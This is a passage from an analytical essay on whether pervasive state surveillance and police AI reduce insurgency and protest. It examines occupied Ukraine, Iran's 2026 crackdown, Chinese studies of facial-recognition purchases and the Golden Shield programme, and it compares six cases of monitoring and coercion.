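Sabotage and assassinations have still continued. In October 2024, a car bomb in Enerhodar killed a security official from the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Ukrainian military intelligence published a video of the explosion. Groups such as Atesh regularly announce attacks on railways and military equipment. Outsiders cannot confirm many of these claims, and both sides have reasons to distort the count, so nobody can say reliably whether Russian monitoring has reduced attacks.

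Ukrainian intelligence officers, rather than local insurgents, carry out some of these attacks. Local resistance members can get money, equipment and instructions from a nearby government, and information they send across the front can help Ukraine aim a missile. Few insurgencies have such support. Informers and phone checks led to many arrests in Kherson during the occupation, which lasted about eight months, but monitoring could not have prevented Ukraine's army from forcing the Russians out of the city in November 2022.

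Russia's system resembles Xinjiang's in its searches, files and detentions. The results differ at least partly because China faces no hostile army across the border.

### Iran

The 2026 uprising in Iran is the clearest recent test of whether pervasive monitoring can keep a population quiet, though most of the protesters were not insurgents. A year earlier, a member of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran had called the country's surveillance technology "really very far-reaching and highly intrusive" (UN News, 2025).

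Iran's system relied more on phones and registers than on smart cameras. Iranians must register their phones and SIM cards to use mobile networks, and since about 2019 a central digital identity has linked people to their online behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). Privately owned security cameras send live pictures to the government. But in December 2025, the month the protests began, Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) judged that full facial recognition in public places was not yet feasible. The state combined local camera systems with databases of phones, identity cards and number plates. Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* adds that human informants helped make up for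 a limited camera network.

The protests began on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed. Some protesters soon received texts saying that the authorities had noted their presence at illegal gatherings, probably from phone location data. The texts may have kept some people at home, but the protests spread to all 31 provinces.

The government then turned to force. By 7 January, more than 40 people had reportedly been killed (UN News, 2026). On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and the killing increased sharply soon afterwards, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses in several cities saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The shutdown stopped protesters from coordinating and hid the killing, but it probably deprived the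 state of some of the phone data it used to track people.

Estimates of the death toll vary more than tenfold:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117, including security forces |
| Rights group cited by the UN mission, by March | More than 7,000 |
| Estimates from mid-January | 12,000–20,000 |
| Researchers writing in April | Possibly more than 30,000 |
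| Estimates reported in July | 35,000–40,000 |

The mid-January range comes from the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran*, the April figure from *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, and the highest from The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres*. The figure of 7,000 is probably too low, because the authorities threatened families and blocked communications. The British bulletin cites a rights group that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. If it confirmed them all, the total would be about 23,300. The higher estimates are possible, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

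Monitoring seems to have mattered more after the shooting. Officials used facial recognition and phone data to choose people for interrogation, and some Iranians said the software or location data had wrongly identified them. A researcher at Holistic Resilience told The New York Times, whose report The Irish Times republished, that the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two later. Ynetnews' *Iran's crackdown continues* describes how agents visited two sisters at 2 a.m., a week after they had joined a protest, and made them hand over their phone passwords. Agents may find dozens of other people to visit by searching an unlocked phone.

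By mid-February a rights group estimated that the state had arrested more than 50,000 people. The UN mission puts the crowds in the millions. Even if only one million people protested, the state arrested no more than about one in 20 of them and had to rely on fear to deter the rest.

By October, many Iranians said that people were too frightened to protest, according to Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), which is based on more than 75 interviews. It describes the fiercest repression in decades, with state media broadcasting confessions and executions. Al-Monitor's *Iran's execution drive intensifies as war provides cover for repression* (2026) also reports more executions of protesters.

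The total number of executions is a poor measure of this campaign. The rights group HRANA counted at least 2,003 in a year, up 29%, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026). But the UN mission found that 48% of the executions in 2025 were for drug offences and only 3% for vague security charges. Those percentages are from before the courts had dealt with January's protesters.

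The American and Israeli bombing that began on 28 February makes it even harder to isolate the effect of monitoring. The war gave people another reason to stay indoors and gave the government a pretext to treat critics as enemy agents. Israel had also hacked the state's own cameras to follow Iranian officials.

Dissent has not disappeared in Iran. In September 2026, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their shops to mark the fourth anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death in police custody. Security forces deployed across the cities, according to Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026). The state can easily identify a closed shop, so these shopkeepers were not relying on anonymity, but they may have been counting on the difficulty of punishing a whole street.

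### Does police AI reduce unrest?

China offers better statistical evidence than Iran's single uprising, because Chinese local governments bought surveillance technology at different times. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police purchases of facial-recognition AI with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

Police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, and might suggest that AI causes unrest.

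Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. Conditions such as thunder and heavy rain affect whether people gather, but the police do not control them. A statistical procedure selected the combinations of 18 weather measures, and of unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, that best predicted local unrest. Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI:

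U = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + other factors

U is unrest, A is the police's existing stock of AI, and W is how favourable the weather is to unrest. The estimates are 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so weather that favours unrest has an effect of 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI. Where the stock is one standard deviation larger, the effect is 0.69, a quarter less.

The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect. This makes sense if a camera deters people mainly when they think the police can identify them.

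Two checks strengthen the result. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the police did not have the same effect, so modern or well-run local government alone does not explain the result. Past unrest also did not change how places responded to the weather.

The evidence is still too weak to establish that AI cuts protest by a quarter. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though two of the four versions are significant at the usual 5% level. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands or threats. Although the weather varied by chance, AI purchases did not, so a police force that bought AI may also have used more informers or made more arrests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

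### What a better-informed state does next

Arrests are especially important because monitoring can lead to more of them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) used the staggered introduction of China's Golden Shield, a police programme that linked population databases, internet surveillance and street cameras, to study the programme's effects.

Xu first compared counties in about 40 prefectures that completed the first phase by 2005 with counties elsewhere. Spending on public security rose by an extra 3.6% to 11.6% in the counties that finished early, depending on the statistical method. For the second phase, which focused mainly on cameras, Xu compared 660 pilot counties and districts with the rest. Each pilot county had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have had. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 for all counties, but it amounts to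 only about 63 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties.

The result holds without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data cannot distinguish between the two.

Xu's theory is that dictators who cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented have to win general goodwill with public services. Once they can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. In line with this, public services grew more slowly in the monitored counties. They had 2.4% fewer hospital beds, for example, than they would otherwise have had.

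In a country with an insurgency, a ruler who cuts clinics because the police can now find agitators may be making a mistake. Insurgents try to show that the state cannot provide services, so the cuts may help them recruit. Surveillance can also encourage dissent more directly. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong sets out a model in which surveillance can either frighten citizens or give them an opportunity to coordinate, depending partly on what public information they have.

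### Why protest is not insurgency

A government cannot use these studies to estimate how much AI would reduce bombings. Cameras can record a lot at a protest because many people must appear in the same place at the same time, but an insurgent attack may need only a few people, who try to avoid being recorded.

A clear picture of an illegal march shows who was there, so the police only have to put names to the faces. Finding a would-be bomber in a picture of a crowded market is harder, because the picture does not show which shopper is planning an attack.

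A warning text or a frozen bank account may keep many protesters at home, but is less likely to stop a committed fighter. A state could therefore become very good at preventing marches but remain poor at finding armed cells. It might also drive a few protesters into those cells by closing off peaceful dissent.

### Can monitoring be separated from coercion?

All six states monitored people heavily, so monitoring alone cannot explain why the results were so different. The states also differed in how many people they detained or killed, who controlled the ground, and whether their opponents had somewhere to retreat to.

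| Case | Detention and force | Control of the ground | Sanctuary or outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Internment, later trials | Mostly the state | Irish Republic, Libyan weapons | Containment, then settlement |
| Kashmir | Preventive detention, many insurgents killed | The state | Pakistan, which denies helping | Few local recruits, occasional massacres |
| Xinjiang | Perhaps a million detained | The state | Almost none within reach | Few reported attacks |
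| Gaza before October 2023 | Blockade and air strikes | Hamas | Iran | Surprise attack |
| Occupied Ukraine | Screening, detention, torture | Russia | Ukraine's government and army | Continuing sabotage |
| Iran | Thousands killed, tens of thousands arrested | The state | Little for protesters | Uprising crushed, some strikes |

Xinjiang and Kashmir are the most useful pair to compare. In both, a powerful state controls the territory and closely watches a discontented Muslim population. India still faces attacks by fighters from across the border, while China faces hardly any. But China also detained far more people, so the comparison cannot show whether the border or the detentions explain the difference.

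In principle, monitoring and detention contribute separately to stopping insurgents. In the invented country with 5,000 insurgents among ten million people, detaining a million people at random would catch about 500 insurgents. Detaining everyone flagged at the low threshold, also about a million people, would catch 4,950. Monitoring would make the detentions about ten times as effective, but 99.5% of the detainees would be innocent. Without the detentions, flagging people would not stop any insurgents.

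A regime willing to detain a tenth of its population can use a surveillance system far too inaccurate for a country with independent courts. In Kress and Szechtman's model, so many innocent victims should produce many new recruits for the insurgents. In Xinjiang, the state may have prevented this partly by detaining many potential recruits as well, closing the border, and watching their relatives. The same measures might have failed in Kashmir or occupied Ukraine, where people could have found weapons and a refuge nearby.

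States have also defeated insurgents without pervasive monitoring. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 by conquering their territory, and a UN panel later found that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months. The Tigers held towns and fought partly as a regular army, so this method would not work against insurgents hidden in a city that supports them. But the example shows that a well-equipped state's victory does not by itself prove that its sensors were decisive.

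The fall in local recruitment in Kashmir is perhaps the best candidate for a success achieved by monitoring, because it was large and happened without mass camps. To show that monitoring caused it, researchers would need to compare similar districts that received cameras or interception at different times, while raids, detentions and border controls stayed the same. Xu came close to this for political prisoners in China. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an insurgency, and it would be difficult because armies usually send more soldiers to the districts where they install cameras.
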